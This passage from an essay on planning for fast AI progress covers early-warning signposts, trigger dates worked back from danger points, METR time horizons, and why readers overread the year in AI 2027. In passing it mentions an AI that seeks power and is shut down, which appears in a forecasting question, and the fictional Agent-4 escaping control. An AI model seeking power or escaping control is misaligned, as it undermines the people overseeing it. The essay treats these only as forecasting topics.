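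London plans its flood defences on the same principle. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates, has protected the city from North Sea surges since 1982. Under its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, the Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood walls, and works back from the water level at which each new defence becomes necessary. After a ten-year review, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050 without having to start a new plan.

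When the sea rises steadily, it is simple to work back from the limit to the trigger. Suppose, with invented figures, that the present defences can handle another 40 centimetres of rise and a replacement takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres during construction, so work has to start once it has risen 25 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, it will rise 30 centimetres during construction, so work has to start after only 10 centimetres. A faster rise therefore lowers the trigger, and the sea also reaches it sooner.

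AI planners have a harder job than the Environment Agency. The sea rises by millimetres a year, tide gauge readings are public, and nobody profits from misreporting sea level.

### What makes a good signpost

A signpost should be more likely in some branches than in others. Suppose a planner gives the fast branch a 20% chance and expects a certain signpost to appear in 90% of fast futures and 30% of other futures. If it appears, the chance of the fast branch rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 3%. A signpost that was equally likely in all futures would leave the chance at 20%, even if it was a dramatic event.

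It also has to appear early enough for the response to work, and it should be hard to game. Companies can train models for a well-known test, and test questions can leak into training data. Finally, somebody has to have the job of watching it. Possible signposts for AI that automates AI research do very differently on these tests:

| Signpost | Separates the branches | Early enough | Hard to game | Who can watch it |
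|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company announces AGI | Poorly, because definitions differ | Perhaps | No | Anyone |
| METR's time horizon | Fairly well | Yes | Fairly, if the tasks stay secret | METR |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Well | Yes | No, because companies choose what to count | AI companies |
| National productivity | Poorly, because modest AI could raise it too | No | Yes | Statistics offices |

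None of these measures passes every test, so a planner would do better to combine the time horizon with some evidence from inside the companies than to keep looking for a perfect one.

### Asking which event would change a forecast

Planners can ask forecasters which early events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute turned this into a procedure called conditional trees. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000.

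The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events at least 10% likely that would change it substantially. The team offered a $1,000 prize for producing one of the best questions. It wrote 75 precise questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters made quick judgements about each. Those superforecasters and 11 experts then spent longer on a shorter list, along with some popular questions from forecasting websites for comparison. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average and the experts at about 17%.

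The score for each question is its value of information, which is how much uncertainty the answer should remove on average. Uncertainty about an event with probability p has a standard measure, entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If an early event has probability q, and the forecast would move to p₁ if it happened and p₀ if it didn't, then:

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

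One superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance. They gave only a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but said their extinction forecast would rise to 10% if it happened. If it didn't, the forecast would fall to about 0.05%. The formula gives a value of 0.0029 against a starting uncertainty of 0.0114, so learning whether this happens would remove about 25% of the uncertainty. The share is so large because half of this person's extinction risk came from cases where the event happens.

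These were some of the most informative questions, scored by the share of uncertainty they would remove:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Experts agree that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be cheap and practical to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
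| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little good | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AGI exists that appears to be aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Both groups ranked the first event highest among the questions for 2030. The question has definite thresholds, such as AI preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Among questions settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites.

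But the table is a poor list of early warnings. The experts' best questions won't have answers until 2070, and a million deaths is an informative sign, but it comes much too late to prevent those deaths. The scores also come from very small groups. The 25% answer above accounts for most of the superforecasters' 3.6% average on the first question, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

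The same event can move people in opposite directions. If there were no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would become more worried about extinction and the superforecasters less worried, possibly because the superforecasters would assume that no AGI existed. Officials who agree to watch a signpost should therefore write down beforehand what they think it would mean.

The interviews took a lot of work, so it would help if AI could find the questions. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from a prediction market. For each question, a model had to propose another that would be settled sooner, within a given 30-day window. The researchers then compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before and after the proposed question was answered. The best model barely beat a baseline that chose times at random. More capable models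 did better, so this may improve, but for now planners should treat AI suggestions as a first draft.

Dai and colleagues measured how much beliefs changed. The conditional trees instead rely on people's predictions of how much their beliefs would change, which McCaslin and colleagues propose checking once answers start arriving in 2030.

### Working back from the danger point

Suppose an agency decides that AI becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon reaches one month of work, or 167 hours, and that its defences take 18 months to prepare. The Thames arithmetic needs one change, because time horizons grow by doubling:

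trigger = danger point ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

If horizons double every four months, 18 months contains 4.5 doublings, and the trigger is 167 ÷ 22.6, or about 7.4 hours. If they double every seven months, there are only about 2.6 doublings, and the trigger is about 28 hours. Other preparation times give these triggers:

| Preparation time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
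|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59 hours | 92 hours |
| 12 months | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| 18 months | 7.4 hours | 28 hours |
| 24 months | 2.6 hours | 16 hours |

The agency doesn't know which doubling time will hold. If it sets the trigger at 7.4 hours and horizons double every seven months, it will be ready 13.5 months early. If it sets the trigger at 28 hours and they double every four months, it will be ready 7.7 months late. If the two doubling times are equally likely, the 7.4-hour trigger is better as long as being a month late does more than 1.75 times as much harm as being a month early, which is an easy condition to meet for defences against a serious danger.

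METR published its latest results, which cover public models, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that the horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon had already passed both 18-month triggers. On that trend, it passed 7.4 hours about nine months earlier and 28 hours about two months earlier.

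From 40 hours, the danger point is about two doublings away. Reaching it would take 7.4 months at the reported pace, or just over 14 months if the doubling time lengthens to seven months. An agency that started an 18-month programme in November 2026 would finish too late in both cases. It could still complete a six-month programme, so it should look for the parts of the longer one that give some protection quickly.

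These triggers also assume that the agency learns about a model's abilities immediately. If testing and publication take three months, the lead time falls to 21 months and the triggers to 4.4 and 21 hours. The delay may well be longer, because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

The danger point is a guess. If the real danger point is two weeks of work instead of a month, every trigger in the table should be halved. But a planner who tests several danger points will at least learn which preparations are already overdue.

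### Indicators and example triggers

Other groups have suggested what governments should watch without working back from a deadline. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) also covers the warning signs discussed at the federation's September 2025 forum on "no regrets" actions. Participants thought standard benchmarks were poor guides to strategic risk and preferred to watch for AI that could:

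- automate a substantial part of research and development
- work on its own over long periods
- contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions

They also suggested watching for more bioweapons activity as AI improves. These are sensible subjects for signposts, but they lack specific values, so two officials could disagree about whether the same system had reached the threshold. The federation's proposal for a government-wide AI risk centre, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center, is more immediately useful because it would give somebody the job of watching.

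Sarma and colleagues link each of their indicators to a disagreement about AI's future:

| Area | What to monitor | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Results on tests that memorised answers can't solve | Whether current methods are enough |
| AI research and development | Share of tasks that AI largely automates, and its part in new research directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
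| Economic use | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How quickly abilities change the economy |
| Computing investment | Training costs, and whether larger runs still produce better models | Whether scaling has diminishing returns |
| Sensitive abilities | Government tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Whether knowledge has become practical capability |

Two example triggers are AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind scenarios with long timelines.

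The first trigger could be close if the reported time horizon of a working week is right, though succeeding at half of a set of test tasks is less demanding than reliably running a real project. The second needs a definition, because a company whose AI writes 90% of its code but chooses none of its experiments would be far past the trigger if measured by lines of code and at zero if measured by research decisions.

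### Review or automatic action

Sarma and colleagues warn against letting their indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and spread rapidly among consumers, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are crossed, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Officials should therefore use indicators to organise regular reviews and as a shared vocabulary.

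The history also supports the opposite conclusion, that triggers should carry binding commitments. No government had promised to act when AI passed a bar exam, so governments could ignore it without breaking a commitment. They could also ignore a trigger that leads only to a review. By the time AI reaches the threshold, companies will have money invested in continuing, and they can argue that this particular threshold doesn't mean much. A binding commitment settles the response before anyone knows who will lose by it. It also saves time, which matters when a year's delay could span three doublings.

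Automatic action works well in some fields. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. Nobody disputes the index, the pause is short, and trading can resume afterwards. AI triggers rarely have all of these advantages. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She based this on her reading of the policy and of a METR report. If an expert has to interpret documents to tell whether a threshold has been crossed, a binding commitment must also specify whose interpretation counts.

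A government could make the cheap, reversible steps automatic and leave the rest to a review with a deadline. For example, when the horizon reached the trigger, testing staff would move to the problem the same week. The minister would have 30 days to start the full programme or publish reasons for not doing so. If the minister did neither, the programme would start anyway. This leaves the minister room for judgement but requires a public justification for not acting.

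### False alarms and tests that run out

A measure can pass its trigger for reasons unrelated to the danger it tracks. The Environment Agency closed the Thames Barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mainly because heavy rain had swollen the river, and only once the following winter. Anyone who judged sea-level rise by the 2013–14 winter alone would have ordered a new barrier decades too soon.

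Time horizons may exaggerate AI's abilities in a similar way. METR mostly uses tasks whose results a computer can check, and AI companies can train models more easily on such tasks. In November 2026, METR added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

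It matters which danger a trigger stands for. An AI with poor judgement might not be able to run a research programme, but it could still be dangerous at hacking, where the attacker can check whether a break-in worked. An agency worried about cyberattacks should therefore give more weight to tasks with checkable results than an agency worried about fully automated research.

Requiring two signs before acting reduces false alarms but misses more fast futures. In the earlier example, one sign raised the chance of the fast branch from 20% to 43%, just above the 42% at which all-out preparation became worthwhile in the regret table. If two such signs are independent within each branch, seeing both raises the chance to 69%, but a planner who waits for both would miss 19% of fast futures instead of 10%. It makes sense to require one sign for a review and two for an expensive programme. AI benchmark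 scores tend to rise together, so a second benchmark would add much less than these figures suggest. Evidence from real workplaces would be a better second sign.

Tests can also become too easy to show further progress. Before the November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An agency waiting for 28 hours would have needed a measurement the test couldn't reliably provide, while the 7.4-hour trigger was within range. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so planners should choose values well below the ceiling and agree in advance on what will replace each test.

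Replacing a test can change a model's estimate even when the model hasn't changed. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% (METR, 2026). With a four-month doubling time, a 55% rise equals about two and a half months of progress. A trigger should therefore specify the test version and success rate, and the agency should recalculate the trigger's value whenever the test changes.

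### Evidence that only the companies hold

The most useful signs of AI speeding up AI research are inside the AI companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking how many experiments AI agents run, how long these last, how often they fail, and which research problems staff hand over to the agents. They want companies to record this in standard formats, so that the companies could later share summaries with regulators without revealing trade secrets. Each company has reasons to refuse if its rivals don't take part, so the researchers think this may need an industry agreement or government help.

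METR's 2026 investigation at Anthropic found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. It also shows that an outsider can learn a lot about a developer while the public may see little of the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

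That may be a fair reason for keeping the evidence from competitors, but it leaves a government unable to check whether its trigger has been reached. Before setting a trigger on internal research, a government should secure access for its own inspectors and agree on how often they will visit. Annual visits would be too rare, because at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months the horizon would grow about tenfold between them. The agreement also needs to cover what happens if a company withholds the figures. The review could then go ahead as though the trigger had been reached, so that the company can't delay it by refusing.

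## Publishing dates that readers will not overread

Few people who hear about a scenario see its probabilities or triggers. They see the title, a news report or the story, and they usually remember one date. Psychologists have tested how stories affect people's estimates since the 1970s, and their results help explain what happened to *AI 2027*.

### What detail does to judgement

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations.

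The invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. But the average estimate was 0.47% in the group that read about the invasion and 0.14% in the group that didn't, so mentioning a possible cause more than tripled it. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few large answers.) Forecasters also thought a 30% fall in American oil consumption was more likely when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36% versus 0.22%).

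Tversky and Kahneman published these results in 1983, along with a test that helps to explain them. They asked students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the question instead gave the age of a different man, Mr G., only 29% made the equivalent mistake. A man's age helps to explain his own heart attack but not someone else's. Good scenarios are full of such explanatory links, because the writer tries to give every event a reason.

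A lack of imagination, rather than an error of logic, may partly explain the Istanbul forecasters' answers. Each person saw only one version of the question, so those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't thought of. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many people make the mistake even when they see both questions. In another version of the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one.

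Whichever explanation is right, people who publish scenarios face the same problem, because their readers see only the detailed version. In the essay *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, applies the Poland result to futurists and warns that readers may accept a large package of unsupported claims because a few central ones sound strong.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem likelier. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the imagined result made no further difference.

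In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their predictions of how many games the team would win. Imagining an outcome can also affect behaviour. In a 1982 study by Gregory and colleagues, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

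For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed possibilities for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. It most affected "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas, when they were judging their own specialty. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, did better because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

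In an invented example, an expert gives a province a 30% chance of leaving its country and a 70% chance of staying. When asked about four ways it could leave, the expert gives each a 15% chance, which adds up to 60%. The chance of staying is still 70%, so the total is 130%. Scaling the numbers down to total 100% makes the chance of leaving 46%, about one and a half times the first answer, although the expert has learned nothing new.

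### Evidence that scenarios open minds

Other experiments are more encouraging for scenario planners. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, reported in 1993 that people tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. This is usually an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker thought scenarios owed some of their power to the same error Tversky and Kahneman had found. A vivid story makes a remote possibility believable enough for people to consider it, which can correct their overconfidence about the future they already expected.

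In experiments published by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues in 2015, practising experts judged long-range investments in transport infrastructure. Their opinion of an investment rose after a scenario in which it would be useful and fell after one in which it wouldn't. Using several scenarios didn't consistently make the experts less confident, but it did lead them to favour more flexible investments, which may matter more to a planner than their stated confidence.

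The number of scenarios explains part of the disagreement. Carroll's students imagined one outcome and shifted their expectations towards it, whereas Schoemaker's participants worked with several conflicting outcomes. But this can't explain Tetlock's results, because his experts also considered several possibilities.

Schoemaker and Tetlock may have measured the same change in different ways. People who take unusual outcomes more seriously will give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, as Schoemaker's participants did, and higher probabilities for unusual events, as Tetlock's did. This change probably helps an executive who has considered only one future, but an expert who already takes many possibilities seriously may end up believing too many of them.

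Granger Morgan and David Keith thought the danger of detailed storylines outweighed the benefit. In a 2008 paper on long-term projections of energy use and carbon emissions, they noted that past projections had been systematically overconfident, and argued that such storylines, without probabilities, were likely to make this worse. Detail also makes it harder for people to think of other routes to the same outcome. A reader absorbed in how Agent-4 escapes control in *AI 2027* may not consider that this could also happen through a company with weaker security or a model nobody was watching.

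Morgan and Keith based their argument mainly on general research into judgement, so their warning that storylines mislead energy planners is well founded but not directly proven. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI scenarios either, although the experiment would be easy to run.

### How people read AI 2027

The scenario attracted far more attention than its authors had expected. On AXRP, Lifland put the reaction at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. Much of it was positive, even from people who disagreed with the scenario but thought it was worth reading. He also thought the name had helped focus readers on timelines more than the team had anticipated. Many readers took away the intended message that AGI could come quickly, but some fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the authors' median.

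In November 2025 the team added its note on modes and medians to the website. At the end of December it released its new model, and in January 2026 several news organisations reported that the authors had postponed the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project published a correction listing these mistakes:

| What the reports did | Which outlets | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident about 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror | The authors had repeatedly stressed their uncertainty |
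| Compared the old most likely year with the new model's result for median inputs | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror | These are different statistics, so they can differ even if nobody has changed their mind |
| Compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median | The Washington Post | The same problem |
| Treated the date shown on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror | It used Lifland's inputs, and Lifland expected AGI later |

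Some headlines were worse than the articles. Inc ran "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", but humanity dies in only one of the scenario's two endings, in 2030. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It correctly called 2027 the authors' most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo saying that their timelines were already longer than that when they published. But it still compared 2027 with the new model's dates, so the forecast for superintelligence appeared to move seven years, from late 2027 to 2034, although the same article described a delay of about three. Three years was much closer to the change in Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030. His most likely year had moved by only a year or two.

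Specialists can blur the same distinction. Sarma and colleagues write that Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030, even though he gave them feedback. The 2027 figure is defensible as his median in January 2025, but not as his median when the scenario came out. They add that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little operational consequence, but it could determine whether an agency that needs 18 months to prepare its defences has them ready in time.

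The team accepts some of the blame and admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, which made the right comparison hard to find. Lifland says that the website labelled the inputs as his, right next to the graphs, but that journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo. The team has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. This is a better remedy than another label because it works even when people don't read the explanation. The November note had been online for weeks when the January articles appeared, and it didn't prevent them.

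### The year in the title

Yudkowsky has written that when he saw the title, he thought it would sacrifice credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. He didn't tell the authors because he didn't expect them to listen. Kokotajlo replied that they had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that staying silent might have been a mistake.

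Kokotajlo had argued for a while for the title *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, but discussions persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. In the team's survey, his first choice was *What 2027 Looks Like*, after his 2021 story about 2026, and his second was *Crunchtime 2027*. In hindsight, he thinks only *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better than the final title. Another participant in the discussion objected that that title would have described the scenario badly, because only about seven paragraphs cover what superintelligence is like.

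Other critics would have kept a specific year but chosen a later one. In an online discussion of Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, one commenter pointed out that the authors' medians had been later than 2027 and suggested setting the story in 2029 or 2030. The commenter worried that once 2027 had passed, the public would dismiss the authors and miss their point.

Lifland replied that a scenario writer can reasonably use the most likely year if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the writer is open about the choice. He said *AI 2027* was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view because giving one person the final say seemed better than designing the story by committee. He added that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between Kokotajlo's and his own.

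His percentile rule is very permissive. In the invented AGI forecast described earlier, with a median of four years from April 2025, it would allow any year from 2027 to 2034. Whether readers overread the date therefore depends almost entirely on how openly the writer explains the choice, and a title has no room for an explanation.

In the same forecast, there is a 68% chance that 2027 ends without AGI, but only a 41% chance that 2029 does. A story set in 2029 would therefore be much less likely to leave its authors looking foolish. But there is also a 47% chance that AGI arrives before 2029 begins, which would catch readers who had planned around that story unprepared. Another commenter defended the earlier date for this reason, saying it is prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

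Both sides have a reasonable case about when to set the story, but the case for putting the year in the title is weaker. One defender of the title thought that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another argued that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly, partly so that others can correct them when it doesn't happen. But the dates could have been just as easy to check inside the scenario. *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo used as an unofficial subtitle, would not have given newspapers a deadline to report.

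### When people act on a date

Published dates can also change what happens. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, a rate he revised to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how this observation, known as Moore's law, became a shared roadmap for the industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association based its technology plans on it, so chipmakers, investors and governments could coordinate research and spending years ahead.

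Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve. The prophecy worked because many companies could act on it and each expected its rivals to do so. It also had to be physically possible, since a roadmap can't make engineers succeed at something nobody knows how to do.

OpenAI's goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is also a target. The company can assign staff and computing power to it, so the date is evidence of OpenAI's intentions. It is weaker evidence of when such a researcher will exist, because companies set ambitious targets partly to motivate employees and attract investors, and because OpenAI has a say in what counts as success. A forecaster who treats the target as an independent prediction could count the same optimism twice, particularly if OpenAI chose its date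 after reading other people's forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues think that both optimistic and pessimistic AGI forecasts affect development. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and can make regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or encourage complacency. Shared dates can also help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulations. The researchers therefore want decision-makers to treat forecasts as influences on AI development as well as descriptions of it.

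A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which makes it harder to judge the forecaster. Suppose a technology would arrive in 2036 if nobody published a forecast, but somebody predicts 2030. If investors respond and bring the arrival forward to 2033, the forecaster is wrong by three years instead of six, without having understood the technology any better. Conversely, if a government reads a warning and prevents the disaster, the forecaster will look like an alarmist.

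*AI 2027* could lead governments to slow AI development or to speed it up. It was meant to show why slowing down at the critical moment would be safer, but an official might notice mainly that the fictional Chinese company is two months behind and decide that America should hurry. Lifland thinks the scenario has brought people into AI safety and given them a clearer picture of the danger. That is plausible, but nobody has compared this effect with the number of people the story persuaded to race. Writers who want to warn people should therefore state beside the date what they want readers to do.

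### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues in his Forethought essay that one number is a bad summary of what anyone knows about advanced AI. His main example is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts. Its median was four years away, and Ord expects almost everyone who heard "four years" to understand roughly three to five. But Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from about one year to more than 25. Forecasters may intend a named year as a median, but Ord says most people treat it as a deadline after which they can complain.

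Ord thinks a policymaker who really understood Kokotajlo's forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when AGI would come. Ord admits that this understates the information in the forecast, but still considers it a much better summary than "four years".

Some disagreements about AGI may come from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it will more likely take 10 or 20. Both statements are true under Ord's forecast. The wording of a milestone adds uncertainty. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers know when they are well below or well above it, but they can't say exactly when they entered it.

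People who have thought about the question also often give wide forecasts. Ord cites a 2023 summary of leading estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. He also shows 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord suggests that averaging the three would be a reasonable starting point.

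Ord used to think there wasn't time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much influence. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next five years, so the book would probably come out in time. He makes a similar case for starting research fields and training students, but he still wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival.

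He also points out that a later arrival would happen in a different world. By 2035, America would have had at least two more presidential elections, today's leading AI companies might have collapsed, and export controls might have led China to build a strong chip industry. So a scenario writer can't produce a late scenario just by adding eight years to every date in *AI 2027*.

Broad timelines are easy to state too vaguely. In the discussion of his essay, Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. "Can't rule out" gives them no probability to plan with. Ord's own forecast of a one-in-five chance within five years and even odds by 2038 is just as short and more useful.

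### Comparing the remedies

A range is the simplest correction to a single date, but it can be too wide to help. Tversky and Kahneman described a good forecast as a compromise between a single figure, which is sure to be wrong, and an interval so broad that it is almost sure to be right. An 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 is honest, but it doesn't show whether 2030 is more likely than 2045. Giving the chance of arrival by each of two or three dates solves this without taking more space.

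Writing several scenarios helps most if they differ on whatever readers are likely to read too much into. The two endings of *AI 2027* show different outcomes but not uncertainty about the date, because they share the same story up to October 2027. To show that uncertainty, *AI 2027* would have needed something like a 2027 story, a 2032 story and a 2045 story.

These stories would need similar amounts of detail. If the 2027 story has named companies, monthly headings and a whistleblower, while the 2045 story is a paragraph about slow progress, the research on imagination suggests that readers will find 2027 more convincing. Writing several stories in equal detail can take a long time, since *AI 2027* alone took more than a year. Authors also can't count on others to supply the alternatives. Lifland was disappointed by how few good scenarios people wrote in response to *AI 2027*, despite all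 the attention it received. A team with limited time could write three ten-page stories instead of one thirty-page story.

Several stories also need probabilities that add up to 100%, or readers may overestimate the chance of each one, as Tetlock's experts did. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* found that intelligence analysts also gave inconsistent probabilities when a question split a possibility into parts. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. That figure covers both steps, so it doesn't show how much the adjustment alone would help. It also comes from analysts who wrote down estimates, which most readers of a scenario never do.

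The easiest remedy is to put a probability beside the story, and wording it as a frequency reduces the problem without removing it. In the health survey, the share of students making the mistake fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, instead of what percentage did. It fell to 11% when students first had to estimate how many of the 100 men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases largely disappear when people think in frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that judgements of frequency can also be badly biased, and the 11% to 25% of students who still made the mistake support that view.

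The equivalent for a dated scenario would be a sentence such as "Out of 100 futures, we expect AGI to arrive during 2027 in about 17, and later than that in about 68." It should appear on the first page and in any image people are likely to share. *AI 2027* had numerical forecasts in a panel beside the text, but a reader can follow the whole story without looking at them.

Authors can also test whether a remedy works before they publish. They could give the draft to 200 people who don't follow AI, with the year in the title for only half of them, then ask everyone when the authors seem to expect AGI and how sure they seem. If most people answer "2027" and "very sure", the draft needs to change, however clear its footnotes are. The test would take very little work compared with a year of writing, and it would provide some of the missing evidence about AI scenarios.

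### One claim rewritten

The January 2026 reports centred on the claim that AI would be able to code autonomously in the 2030s instead of 2027. It doesn't identify whose forecast it is, it mixes a most likely year with a model's output, and it gives no probabilities. The group had also changed its definition of the coding milestone between the two forecasts, so AGI allows a cleaner comparison. A better version, using the figures available that month, would be:

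Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks there is an even chance that AI will match top human experts at almost all mental work by the end of 2030. When the scenario came out in April 2025, his even-odds date was 2028. He still sees roughly a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives by the end of 2027, and at least a one-in-ten chance that it takes until after 2050.

This version names the forecaster, defines the milestone and compares a median with a median. It is also about 80 words long, and an editor who needs to shorten it will probably cut the last sentence first. If there is room for only one line, "Human-level AI by 2030 is a coin toss, says AI 2027 author" is better because readers are unlikely to mistake a coin toss for a deadline, though it leaves out the change since 2025. "AI 2027 author moves even-odds date for human-level AI from 2028 to 2030" would be accurate,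 but most readers would remember only that AI is due in 2030.

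## Grading a scenario and revising it

A trial on 200 readers can show whether people understand a forecast, but someone has to compare the forecast with what happens to find out whether it is any good. A scenario written as a story is hard to grade this way unless its writer prepared for grading before publishing it.

### Turning a story into claims

A claim can be scored if its author fixes the measure, the deadline and the judge before anyone knows the outcome. These are possible conversions of three events in *AI 2027*:

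| In the story | Measure and deadline | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI begins to take jobs in late 2026 | US employment of software developers is at least 5% lower in December 2027 than in December 2025 | Official labour statistics |
| China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 | By February 2028, the US government publicly accuses China of stealing a leading American model | A named person who reads the official statements |
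| Agent-3 matches the company's best engineer in March 2027 | By March 2028, a leading AI company has moved at least half its software engineers to other work because AI does their jobs | Two outsiders who decide separately, and a third if they disagree |

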